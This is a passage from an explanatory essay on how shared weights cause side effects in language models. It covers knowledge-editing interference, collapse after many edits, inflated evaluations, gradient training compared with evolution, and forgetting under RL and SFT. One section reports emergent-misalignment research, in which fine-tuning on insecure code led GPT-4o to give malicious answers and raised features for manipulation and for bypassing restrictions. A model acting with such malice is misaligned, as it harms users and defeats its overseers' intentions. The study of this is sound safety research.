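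$$\rho = 1-(1-q)^3$$

The correlation would be 0.88 if half of the pairs had a similarity above 0.7, but only 0.03 if one pair in a hundred did. In Llama 3, even the most connected fact has a similarity above 0.7 with only 89 of the other 11,426 facts, so fewer than one pair in a hundred does. CLaRE may still be good at finding the rare pairs at risk, but a correlation of 0.9 in a selected sample is weak evidence of how well it ranks ordinary pairs.

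The figures for Llama 3 are also inconsistent. The main results give correlations of 0.80 to 0.88 for the shift in next-token scores. A later comparison of layers, which Baser and colleagues say used the same pairs and methods, gives 0.62 to 0.71.

The reason two facts score as similar by this measure is harder to determine. A language model reads from left to right, so the vector at the last token of "Germany" in "The official language of Germany is" contains information from the words before it. "The official language of Poland is" begins with the same words and also names a European country. The similarity of 0.84 between these two facts could come from the shared wording, the shared kind of subject, or both. Other high-scoring examples have similar endings, such as "Italian Republic" and "Dutch Republic", which have a similarity of 0.93. GPT-J's first layer showed the same pattern.

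Wording cannot be the whole explanation, because the most connected facts in GPT-J, which are about film stars and singers, cover birthplaces, employers, spouses and burial places. One cluster contains 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, with 87.9% of its links between different subjects. This looks like overlap between people of a similar kind. Baser and colleagues list Kate Winslet's citizenship as a fact that "affects" 1,257 others, but this number counts facts with a similarity above 0.7 and does not come from editing her citizenship and checking which facts changed.

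High similarity did not always lead to a large disturbance. After an edit that changed Denmark's capital to London, the log-probability of Stockholm as Sweden's capital changed by only 0.07, although the two facts had a similarity of 0.88. The list of supposedly small effects also includes a log-probability change of 2.12 for the official language of the Dutch Republic, which is a factor of about eight in probability if the logarithms are natural.

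An earlier study gives mixed support to the idea that similarity determines the damage. In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) argued that damage to facts about the same subject is one case of damage to facts that lie close together inside the model. They reported severe effects on 16.51% of unrelated facts even with the best existing method. They linked facts with similar embeddings and measured how much perplexity rose at different distances from the edits. After 50 ROME edits to scattered facts, it rose by 981 for the edits' nearest neighbours and 995 for unlinked facts. When they linked facts by real-world relations instead, it rose by 922 for direct neighbours and 666 for unlinked facts. Increases this large may mean that the model had broken down generally, which would hide any smaller effect of similarity. With MEMIT,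 most changes were too small to reveal a pattern.

None of these studies varied wording and meaning independently. An experimenter could do so by asking about the same fact in differently worded prompts, and about unrelated subjects in identically worded ones. If disturbances depended on the wording, engineers could treat many of them as accidents of phrasing. If they depended on the kind of subject, the cause would more likely be features that the facts legitimately share.

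### When one overlap helps and harms

The same overlap can both propagate an edit to related facts that should change and damage facts that should not. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured both effects after single edits to GPT-J. Across five methods, an average of 62.5% of the facts that should have changed took their correct new value, while 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same became wrong. More propagation did not always come with more damage. AlphaEdit propagated 66.8% of the required changes and damaged 71.2% of the other facts. GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts, propagated 68.2% and damaged 54.5%.

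Huang and colleagues then sorted the edits into thirds by how close their keys were to the keys of neighbouring facts. For facts that should have stayed the same, damage increased with closeness. For facts that should have changed, propagation was best at moderate closeness and could fall again when the keys were very close. Similar gradients correlated with better propagation for most methods but less strongly with damage, in line with Qin and colleagues' result. The clearest warning sign for damage was a tight cluster of keys among the facts to be preserved, though all of these patterns are correlations.

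The fall in propagation at high closeness follows from the way a matrix works. If two keys $k_i$ and $k_j$ pass through the same matrix $W$, their outputs differ by

$$Wk_i - Wk_j = W(k_i-k_j)$$

When two facts have nearly identical keys, their outputs must be nearly identical too, unless the matrix is very large. That helps if both facts need the same new value, as with two names for the same person, but it is a problem if one needs "Syria" and the other "Arabic". ROME's subject-based keys make this conflict worse, which may be why a model answers a question about language with the new citizenship.

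The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose is to plan the new values together before changing any weights. For an edit and the facts that should change with it, their method chooses outputs $v_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^*\mid v_i) + \alpha\sum_i (1+d_i)\,|v_i-Wk_i|^2 + \beta\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}\,|v_i-v_j|^2$$

The first sum rewards outputs that produce the intended answers $o_i^*$. The second penalises large shifts, especially when a fact's key points in nearly the same direction as the key of a fact to be preserved, so that $d_i$ is close to 1. The third penalises very different outputs for facts with nearby keys, since $s_{ij}$ grows as the distance between the keys shrinks. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two penalties. If the planned outputs still fail to produce the intended answers, the method does not make the edit, which happened for 3.7% of requests.

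On Llama 3 8B, removing one penalty at a time had different effects on the two failures.

| Version of the method | Logical generalisation (should change) | Relation specificity (should stay) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.1% | 72.4% |
| Without the penalty on large shifts | 70.8% | 56.1% |
| Without the penalty on different outputs | 61.2% | 68.3% |

The best competing methods scored 63.1% and 58.7% on these two measures. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that propagation and damage have partly separate causes. But removing the penalty on large shifts removed all restraint on their size, not just the extra weight for closeness, so the drop to 56.1% does not prove that closeness caused the damage.

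A high propagation score also does not show that the model derived related facts from a single change, because Huang and colleagues gave every method a list of those facts to edit along with the main one. It shows only that a method can write several compatible facts at once. They acknowledge that leaving some of the implied facts out of the edit would better test whether the model derives them.

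### From narrow training to broad misconduct

Fine-tuning can have side effects far beyond related facts. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with deliberate security flaws, and it then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment. In one control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. The side effect therefore depended on the apparent intention behind the code as well as the code itself.

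Training on things other than flawed code can also cause emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect after fine-tuning on various synthetic datasets, after reinforcement learning on reasoning models, and in models without any safety training. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues produced it by training models to stop refusing requests in a specific domain, such as cybersecurity (*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*).

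The effect is large, but it appears in only a minority of a model's answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), between 16.67% and 35.00% of answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject of the training data. Models fine-tuned on well-behaved examples from the same domains rarely gave misaligned answers, so the cause was the content of the examples rather than fine-tuning itself.

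The leading explanation is that the model already has features for kinds of character, or personas, and that training on bad examples strengthens the wrong ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used sparse autoencoders to compare models' features before and after fine-tuning, and found several "misaligned persona" features. A "toxic persona" feature controlled misaligned behaviour most strongly and could be used to predict whether a model would become misaligned.

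*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* manually classifies the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most during fine-tuning. Most had no obvious connection with alignment and concerned things like conversation format. Among the rest, however, the same categories recurred in every model. Features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to bypass restrictions rose, while those for refusal, empathy, crisis response and assistant identity fell. So a single persona feature may have the strongest influence without being the only feature that changes.

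A feature that appears after fine-tuning might be a symptom of misalignment rather than its cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by identifying a small set of persona directions before any misaligned fine-tuning, then comparing the effects of intervening on them with the effects of intervening on matched random directions. It concludes that the persona directions are a cause of the misconduct. If so, fine-tuning did not have to build a malicious character from scratch, which would help explain how narrow training can have such broad effects.

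### A shared feature or a nearby one?

In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues use superposition to explain emergent misalignment. They argue that when fine-tuning strengthens a harmless target feature, it also strengthens nearby harmful features because their directions overlap. They derive this effect from the gradient and test it on several language models.

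As in the pentagon, when training shifts the activation vector towards the target feature, the reading of a harmful feature changes in proportion to the overlap between the two features' directions. Accidental overlap alone would be a weak cause. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so an unrelated harmful feature would receive less than 2% of the shift, and about half of such features would move the opposite way. A strong effect requires harmful features to lie much closer to the target than chance would put them. A feature for deliberately unsafe code might well lie close to one for malice because the two are related in meaning. The side effect would then still occur through overlap, but the shared meaning would explain why the directions overlap so much.

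Repeating an experiment in different models helps to show whether side effects follow meaning or accidental overlap. When Olah and colleagues trained a second copy of a toy network, the useful connections recurred but the interference did not. Emergent misalignment recurs in separately trained models, and similar categories of features rise and fall. This is unlikely if each case depends on a chance arrangement. Soligo and colleagues, cited in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, also found that separately fine-tuned models converge on nearly the same direction for misalignment. This evidence is weaker if the models all started from the same base model, because they would have inherited the same accidental overlaps.

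Training loss also provides evidence on this question. If the harmful feature rose only because it happened to lie near the useful one, its rise would not help the model fit the training examples. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* compares models that became generally misaligned with models that learned to misbehave only in the narrow domain. The general solution reached a lower training loss, even after allowing for the size of the change, and was more robust to perturbation. This suggests that a general tendency towards harm itself helps predict harmful examples.

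Emergent misalignment therefore looks more like vertical than horizontal pleiotropy, if vertical pleiotropy broadly includes effects that share an underlying factor, as it does for Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues. Removing superposition would not prevent it. A network with perfectly separate features could still have a feature for a malicious character, and many behaviours could depend on it. If strengthening that feature were the easiest way to predict insecure code, training would strengthen it, and the other behaviours would change too.

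The misalignment was easy to repair, which fits this account. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored alignment. That would be enough if most of the misconduct depended on a few shared features, but it would probably have missed some side effects if training had caused many unrelated ones.

No experiment has yet settled the question by varying superposition while keeping a model's features the same. Minegishi and colleagues' mechanism may also add to the effect, because a shared persona feature can itself overlap with others. But a narrow solution exists, so the models could have learned the bad behaviour without the general misconduct. To get that solution, the researchers had to penalise departures from the original model's predictions. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model went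 back to the general solution.

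## Why do models degrade after many edits?

Keeping a model up to date would take thousands of edits, but over a long series of edits, models forget earlier edits, lose unrelated facts and get worse at general tasks such as summarising a text. Interference between overlapping keys should cause damage to build up in this way. But other causes can produce the same decline, and some of the worst early results came from a software bug.

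### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied four editing methods to GPT-2 XL, Llama 1 and Llama 2, then tested the edited models on eight tasks, including arithmetic, summarisation and sentiment analysis. With ROME, scores fluctuated but tended to fall as edits accumulated. With KN, which alters a few neurons that it associates with a fact, a single edit brought scores on every task close to zero.

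Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, tracked the decline more closely. They used ROME to make series of 1,000 edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and regularly tested the models on earlier edits and four language tasks. At first the models slowly lost earlier edits and got slightly worse at the tasks. Then a single edit erased nearly all the earlier ones and made the models fail all four tasks, and later edits stopped working. This collapse came after between 100 and 1,000 edits with ROME, and after about 1,400 with MEMIT on GPT-J.

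To test whether the collapse depended on a build-up of earlier edits, the researchers applied the edit that triggered it to a fresh copy of the model. With ROME, the fresh copy also collapsed, and its weights moved about 400 times as far as in a normal edit. With MEMIT, the fresh copy survived, so the earlier edits must have contributed to the collapse.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, counted the single edits that break a model. They used ROME to edit each of the 21,919 facts in a standard collection, each time on a fresh copy of the model. The number of edits that raised perplexity above 1,000 was 77 for GPT-2 XL, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama 2. At GPT-J's rate, a random series of edits would include its first such edit after about 258 on average, and only 2% of series would reach 1,000 edits without one. Random encounters with these edits are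 therefore enough to explain when ROME's collapses occurred.

The same researchers then made 107 edits in a row to Llama 2, using either these hard facts or ordinary ones.

| Model | Perplexity | Common-sense questions (guessing gives 50%) | Predicting the last word of a passage | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 37 | 78.5% | 68.1% | 18.6% |
| ROME, ordinary facts | 38 | 78.0% | 67.3% | 17.3% |
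| MEMIT, ordinary facts | 100 | 70.7% | 49.2% | 1.2% |
| ROME, hard facts | about 10¹¹ | 54.0% | 0% | 0% |
| MEMIT, hard facts | about 68,500 | 52.6% | 0% | 0.1% |

On ordinary facts, ROME did almost no harm and MEMIT did a good deal of harm, even though MEMIT had lasted longer than ROME on GPT-J. So results for one model are a poor guide to results for another.

### A fault in the code

ROME's sudden collapses came from the coding mistake that mixed averaged and bare keys. If interference had caused the collapses, correcting the code would have made little difference, but *Rebuilding ROME* reports a large improvement. After 5,000 edits in a row to GPT-J, the corrected method had an overall score of 80.2, compared with 57.5 for the original. This score combines success on the edited facts, on paraphrases and on neighbouring facts. A third version, which used only the bare key, scored 75.6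 and also avoided a sudden collapse, so the problem was mixing the keys rather than choosing the wrong one.

*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* found that, after the correction to consistent keys, only 5% of the edits that used to break GPT-2 XL worked, because the bare key in the test prompt was very different from the averaged key in the edit. Adding random text before the prompt raised the success rate to 100%.

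The gradual decline remained after the correction, and the corrected method's updates kept growing as edits accumulated. The fault therefore explains the sudden collapses but not the gradual decline, which has another cause, possibly interference.

### How evaluation inflated success

Many early tests also made edits look more successful than they were. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that three language models had answered wrongly, edited in the right answers, and scored the results in two ways. The usual method gives the model the correct preceding tokens each time it predicts the next token of the answer, and ignores anything beyond the length of the correct answer. The realistic method puts instructions before the question, lets the model write until it stops, and uses another language model to judge whether the answer is right.

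The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, while GRACE and WISE store edits in added memory. The table uses the corrected version of ROME.

| Method | Single edits, usual scoring | Single edits, realistic scoring | After 1,000 edits in a row, realistic scoring | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100% | 56.0% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
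| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 100% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% | 10.4% |

The paper reports average success of 9.3% after 1,000 edits for all methods except FT-M. However, its results across the three models average 9.3% with FT-M included and about 3% without it.

These failures are hard to reconcile with *Rebuilding ROME*, where the corrected method succeeded on 97.9% of 5,000 edits. That study counted an edit as successful if the new answer was more probable than the old one, so an edit could pass even if the model couldn't produce either answer. But lenient scoring can't be the whole explanation, because ROME's success rate in *The Mirage of Model Editing* was only 3–11% after 1,000 edits, even with the usual scoring. The choice of models and facts must also matter.

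Batching provides some evidence that interference between edits causes the degradation. MEMIT did best when it inserted all 1,000 facts in one calculation, although no method reached 30% even then. Only a joint calculation can allow for overlap between the new facts, which would explain the advantage if edits interfere. In a smaller test, Llama 3 received five successive batches of 20 facts. Success on the first batch fell sharply as later batches arrived, which also fits interference.

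However, new edits also became less successful. Simple interference does not explain this, because each new edit should correct any earlier disturbance to its own fact. MEMIT does trade off new facts against old ones, but a steady fall in its success suggests that the edited layers had stopped working properly with the rest of the model.

### Growth of the edited matrix

One reason might be that repeated edits increase the norm of the edited matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) tracked this norm in GPT-2 XL under four types of editing method. The norm of the edited matrices always rose, while the other matrices stayed the same and scores on eight tasks declined. An edited layer adds its output to the running vector, so a matrix with a much larger norm could outweigh what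 the other layers contribute.

*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) analyses this growth for the simplest form of ROME's update, with $C$ set to the identity matrix. The edit then replaces only the part of the matrix that acts along the key $k_n$, and

$$\|W_n\|^2 = \|W_{n-1}\|^2 + \frac{|v_n|^2-|W_{n-1}k_n|^2}{|k_n|^2}$$

The matrix's norm grows whenever the new value $v_n$ is longer than the value it replaces. If new values are longer by a fixed proportion, each edit increases the norm by about the same percentage, so the norm grows exponentially. *Norm Anchors* derives exponential growth and reports that it occurred in its experiments.

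This account is largely compatible with interference. If all the edited keys were at right angles, each edit would lengthen a different part of the matrix, the old values would be the same as before editing began, and the norm would grow at most linearly. Exponential growth requires each edit to lengthen the outputs for later keys as well, which can happen only if the keys overlap.

Other studies emphasise the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest stretching factor to its smallest. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) tracks it over a series of edits as a possible explanation for lost abilities. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) attributes the degradation to adding updates to the matrix, which raises both the norm and the condition number. In its simulation, multiplying the matrix by random rotations instead kept both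 measures steady. But steady measures do not guarantee a working model, since multiplying a matrix by −1 leaves both unchanged and reverses the sign of every output.

An experimenter could separate growth from interference by scaling the edited matrix back to its original norm. This would leave the interference coefficients unchanged, because they depend only on the keys. If the model's abilities returned, growth would be the main cause; otherwise, interference would be more likely. Nobody seems to have published this test. Limiting the length of new values would not separate the two causes, because smaller shifts also disturb other facts less.

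### Over-fitting to the edit

Another explanation, from Gu and colleagues, is that each update fits the new fact too closely and changes the weights more than necessary. They measured how far ROME moved the weights of GPT-2 XL.

| Number of edits | Total absolute change in the weights | Share of weights that changed by more than 17.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,079 | 10.0% |
| 5 | 27,072 | 28.9% |
| 10 | 52,245 | 46.2% |
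| 15 | 63,248 | 52.2% |

After 15 edits, the total change in the weights was about seven times that of one edit. Fifteen independent updates of equal size would give a factor of about four, and fifteen identical ones would give 15, so the updates either partly pointed the same way or got larger. The weights moved a long way, but these figures don't show that over-fitting was the reason.

Gu and colleagues then tried to remove the unnecessary part of each update with RECT, a method that keeps the 40% of entries that change most relative to the original weight and sets the rest to zero. RECT retained more than 94% of the success on edited facts and paraphrases. It also preserved question answering and summarisation better than full updates did, but helped less with sentiment analysis. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) similarly attributes the decline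 under ROME to noise in the updates. But trimming an update also makes it smaller, which would reduce interference even if nothing had been over-fitted.

Better evidence for over-fitting comes from what a model writes after a single edit, before edits can interfere with each other. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Llama 3 answered 95.4% of ROME-edited questions correctly when its output was cut off at the length of the right answer, but 47.8% when it could continue until it stopped. One edited model answered a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. The search for a new value rewards the right answer but not what should follow it, so this failure affects the edited fact itself.

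Over-fitting might also cause the loss of general ability. A researcher could test this by comparing two shifts of equal length for the same key, one fitted to a single prompt and the other to many phrasings. If the first did more damage to unrelated tasks, over-fitting would explain the difference, since interference would be similar in size for both. None of these studies reports such a comparison.

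### AlphaEdit and the limits of projection

If interference is the problem, a natural remedy is to change the matrix only in directions that existing keys hardly use. ROME's factor $C^{-1}$ already favours such directions, and *AlphaEdit* (2024) makes the preference strict. It estimates $KK^T$ from the stored keys and finds the perpendicular directions along which this matrix is close to zero. If these directions are the columns of $U$, the projection is

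$$P = UU^T$$

and the method adds $\Delta P$ to the weights instead of $\Delta$. For any stored key $k$ that lies entirely within the protected directions, $Pk = 0$, so

$$(W+\Delta P)k = Wk$$

and its output does not change. AlphaEdit also penalises changes to the outputs of earlier edits. The paper reports that adding the projection improved most methods of ROME's type by 36.7% on average, in tests on Llama 3, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

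Later tests by other researchers were less favourable to AlphaEdit. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* made up to 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. AlphaEdit doubled the norm of the edited matrices, compared with a tenfold increase for MEMIT, but the norm still rose with every edit. In the tests by Baser and colleagues, the projection did not eliminate AlphaEdit's side effects, and similarity between facts inside the model still predicted them.

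The projection also has a geometric limit. Suppose that it protects $k$ of a layer's $d$ perpendicular directions. A random update spreads its squared length evenly over all $d$ on average, so the share that survives is

$$\frac{d-k}{d} = 1-\frac{k}{d}$$

A new key loses the same share if its direction is random. Suppose there are three directions, the projection protects the first, and the new key is $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$. The projection leaves only $(0, 0.6, 0)$, so the update must produce the same change in output from an input of length 0.6 instead of 1. The smallest such update is 1.67 times as large as it would be without the projection.

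The next table applies this to a layer with 16,384 neurons, the same width as in GPT-J. The last column gives the typical interference coefficient between two new facts, which is $1/\sqrt{d-k}$ because their keys now overlap in fewer dimensions.

| Share of directions protected | Squared length that survives | Size of the update needed | Typical interference between new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 0.008 |
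| 50% | 50% | 1.4 | 0.011 |
| 90% | 10% | 3.2 | 0.025 |
| 99% | 1% | 10 | 0.078 |

Protecting old facts more strongly therefore makes updates larger and increases interference between new facts. If every edit must also be preserved exactly, each one uses up another direction. With 90% of the directions already protected, 1,638 edits with independent keys would use up the rest. The number of protected directions has much the same role as the number of traits in Fisher's model, because increasing either leaves less of a random change usable.

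AlphaEdit probably works less well on real keys than on random ones, because it protects the directions that ordinary text uses most, and a new subject's key is likely to have most of its length in those directions. An engineer can protect fewer directions to make room for new edits, but stored facts will then change more.

For a given shift, ROME's update already minimises the total squared disturbance to the stored keys. Projecting the update can redistribute this disturbance or increase it, but cannot reduce the total. If AlphaEdit preserves more over a long series of edits, the advantage must come from something this total leaves out, such as AlphaEdit's penalty on changes to earlier edits.

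### Editing without changing the weights

Engineers can avoid interference in the weights by storing new facts outside them. GRACE, for example, keeps a list of activations from one layer, each paired with an output that leads to the new answer. If a later input produces an activation close enough to a stored one, GRACE substitutes the stored output. Otherwise the model runs as before, which is why GRACE preserved every unrelated answer after 1,000 edits.

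It also explains why GRACE rarely gave the new answer. In single-edit tests on Llama 3, GRACE scored 99.8% under the usual scoring when the question had the same form as in the edit. Adding task instructions before the question reduced this to 41.2%, and also letting the model generate the answer itself reduced it to 3.6%. The instructions presumably moved the activation too far from the stored one. Accepting more distant matches would catch more rephrased questions, but it would also change answers to questions about other things. The overlap between facts therefore makes it hard to decide when to use the memory.

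WISE edits a copy of part of the model and uses either the copy or the original for each input. This leaves the original weights intact, but that helps little if the system often uses a damaged copy. After 1,000 edits with WISE, models answered between 6.0% and 19.5% of the edited questions correctly, depending on the model, and preserved at most 18.4% of unrelated answers.

A simpler option is to keep the facts as text and put them in the prompt. In tests by Cohen and colleagues, this handled implied facts much better than ROME, but it still made some answers wrong that should have stayed the same, even though no weights had changed. At 15 tokens each, 10,000 facts would also add 150,000 tokens to every prompt.

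Retrieval avoids that by searching a collection of documents and adding only the relevant passages. Baser and colleagues note that it can fail if the passages are inaccurate or the model misreads them. The search can also miss a fact that the question does not mention. For example, the collection might record a new sibling for Prince, but a question about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records contains neither person's name. The system would first have to work out that Prince was the founder and then search again.

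## Do shared weights slow gradient training as pleiotropy slows evolution?

Large changes to a model usually come from further training, not from edits to single facts. In Fisher's model, pleiotropy slows adaptation because mutations point in random directions and mostly disturb traits that were already well adapted. Gradient training calculates a direction that accounts for every behaviour in the loss, so shared weights don't slow it in the same way. It can still disrupt behaviours that the loss leaves out.

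### A random step and a gradient step

Suppose the loss is an evenly curved bowl,

$$L(w) = \frac{a}{2}\,|w-w^*|^2$$

where $w$ lists $n$ weights, $w^*$ lists their best values and $a$ is the curvature. A random direction has an average absolute cosine of about $0.8/\sqrt n$ with the direction to $w^*$, which is 0.08 for 100 weights and 0.016 for 2,500. Even if every random step had the better of its two signs and the ideal length, the squared distance to $w^*$ would shrink by a fraction of only $1/n$ per step on average. Halving the distance would take about 140 steps with 100 weights and 3,500 with 2,500.

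The gradient of this loss is $a(w-w^*)$, which points directly away from the optimum. Subtracting $1/a$ times the gradient from $w$ therefore reaches $w^*$ in one step for any $n$.

Sharing does not spoil the calculation. If the loss is a sum over behaviours, $L=\sum_j L_j$, then the gradient for weight $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial L_j}{\partial w_i}$$

Gradient descent moves a weight that affects a thousand behaviours in the direction that helps them most in total, whereas mutations arise whether or not they are beneficial.

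Getting this information also takes little compute. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, works backwards through the layers and finds the effect of every weight in one pass. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) uses the common estimate that, for each token, running a model takes two arithmetic operations per weight and training takes six. Training includes running the model, so the gradient accounts for the other four operations, about twice as many as the run itself. Testing each weight separately would take an extra run for every weight.

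### Compensating for side effects

Evolution can repair a mutation's side effects through a later, compensatory mutation, but the first mutation has to survive until the second arises. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, describe an extreme case in which two traits, such as an organism's body and heart, must match for it to survive. If each of the two necessary mutations occurred in one birth in a million, both would occur in one birth in a trillion.

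If a small joint change to two weights lowers the loss, a gradient step changes both at once. If every small change raises the loss, training gets stuck, as evolution can, even if a large change would help.

Organisms can also compensate as they develop. Blood vessels grow in response to signals from tissue that needs oxygen, so a mutation that enlarges an organ doesn't need a matching mutation for its blood supply. Kaznatcheev and Kording liken backpropagation to this kind of adjustment. In their analogy, a researcher's change to the algorithm corresponds to a mutation, and training corresponds to development. A training step and a mutation would then belong to different levels, but the comparison of their directions would still hold.

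### Uneven curvature and noise

Real losses curve more sharply in some directions than in others. A step of size $\eta$ multiplies the remaining error along a direction with curvature $a_i$ by $1-\eta a_i$. The step has to be small enough for the most sharply curved direction, which makes progress slow along the flattest. If the largest curvature is $\kappa$ times the smallest and $\eta$ is one divided by the largest, halving the error in the flattest direction takes about $0.7\kappa$ steps when $\kappa$ is large. The number of steps depends on $\kappa$ and not directly on the number of weights.

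Overlap can increase $\kappa$, so shared weights can still slow training. Suppose a network computes two quantities by projecting the same weight vector $w$ onto two unit vectors whose cosine is $c$. If the loss is half the sum of the two squared errors, its curvatures are $1+c$ and $1-c$.

| Overlap $c$ | Ratio of curvatures $\kappa$ | Steps to halve the slower error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 (neighbours in the pentagon) | 1.9 | 1 |
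| 0.90 | 19 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 138 |

The slow direction is the one that distinguishes the two quantities, so training quickly captures what they have in common and takes longer to separate them. Optimisers that adjust the step size for each weight can reduce this delay but do not always remove it.

Noise can bring back a dependence on $n$. Training estimates the gradient $g$ from a batch of $B$ examples. If each example adds independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every weight's gradient, the best step on the evenly curved bowl removes on average a fraction

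$$\frac{|g|^2}{|g|^2+n\sigma^2/B}$$

of the loss. If the total noise $n\sigma^2$ is 100 times $|g|^2$, one example removes about 1% of the loss, a batch of 100 removes half and a batch of 1,000 removes 91%. Larger batches can therefore make up for the extra noise, at the cost of more computation. It is also unclear how often the assumption holds, because adding weights to a real network need not add noise in proportion.

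### When two tasks conflict

The gradient of one task's loss gives no protection to another task. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of two tasks, with a cosine of −0.3. By the same calculation as for the gradients of two facts, a small step $-\eta g_1$ changes the second loss by about

$$-\eta\, g_1\cdot g_2 = 0.3\,\eta\,|g_1|\,|g_2|$$

so the second task gets worse. With a positive cosine it would improve. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the sign of this dot product to distinguish transfer between tasks from interference. Methods such as GEM and PCGrad alter the step when the sign is negative, for example by removing the part of $g_1$ that opposes $g_2$.

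The table shows the effect of three possible steps when $|g_1|=2$, $|g_2|=1$ and $\eta=0.01$.

| Direction of the step | Change in first loss | Change in second loss |
|---|---|---|
| Down the first gradient | −0.040 | +0.006 |
| Down the sum of both gradients | −0.034 | −0.004 |
| Down the first gradient, without the conflicting part | −0.036 | 0 |

Avoiding harm to the second task reduces progress on the first by only 9%, because the fraction lost is the square of the cosine between the two gradients. But this requires knowing the second gradient. Joint training also lowers the total loss, but not necessarily the loss on each task. If $|g_1|$ were 4 instead of 2, a step down the gradient of the summed loss would raise the second loss by 0.002.

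Knowing both gradients does not help when two tasks conflict completely. Suppose the tasks share a single weight $w$, with losses $(w-1)^2$ and $(w+1)^2$. Joint training settles at $w=0$, where both losses are 1 and any gain on one task harms the other. A second weight that is active in only one of the tasks would remove the conflict. Whether two behaviours have to be traded off therefore depends partly on the network's spare capacity.

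### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Fine-tuning a model only on a new task leaves its old behaviours unprotected. Researchers call the resulting damage catastrophic forgetting, and its severity depends on the kind of training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

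Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared RL and SFT on Qwen 2.5 3B, a three-billion-parameter language model. They trained it to solve maths problems, answer chemistry questions or use software tools, with dozens of combinations of settings, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. RL improved performance on the new task with almost no loss elsewhere. With SFT, the model reached similar accuracy but lost older abilities, especially after maths training.

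To look for the cause, the researchers trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so the network could succeed in many ways. They asked which measure of change best predicted how much the network forgot about clothing.

| Measure of change | Share of variation in forgetting explained ($R^2$) |
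|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model, on the new task | 0.96 |
| Total absolute change in the weights | 0.34 |
| Change in weights, scaled by their importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Total absolute change in activations | 0.52 |

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved. In the language models, it explained 71% of the variation. The distance the weights moved was a poor predictor, much as the number of altered DNA letters would poorly predict a mutation's effect on an organism. Fisher's model also measures a mutation's size by its effects on traits.

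RL tends to keep the divergence small because it reweights answers that the model already gives. Suppose that, for an even image, the original network answers "4" 40% of the time, "2" 18%, "0" 2% and an odd digit 40%. Keeping the correct answers in proportion gives "4" 67%, "2" 30% and "0" 3%, whose KL divergence from the original answers is 0.51. If SFT trains the network to call every even digit "0", the divergence is 3.9. Both solutions are fully correct. (These figures measure the divergence in the opposite direction from the table. That version predicted forgetting almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.93.)

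For the small network, Shenfeld and colleagues then chose SFT labels that were correct and as close as possible to its original answers. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL, which is good evidence that the chosen solution matters more than the algorithm. They also compared individual training steps with the gradient of the old task. Steps that caused a larger divergence on the new task tended to point more in the direction of forgetting. They leave open whether the damage comes from interference between representations, limited capacity or something else.

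In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference in larger models. Their SFT examples came from a 70-billion-parameter model, and the RL method was GRPO, which compares several of the model's answers to the same question. The table shows changes in percentage points. A negative drop means the other tasks improved slightly.

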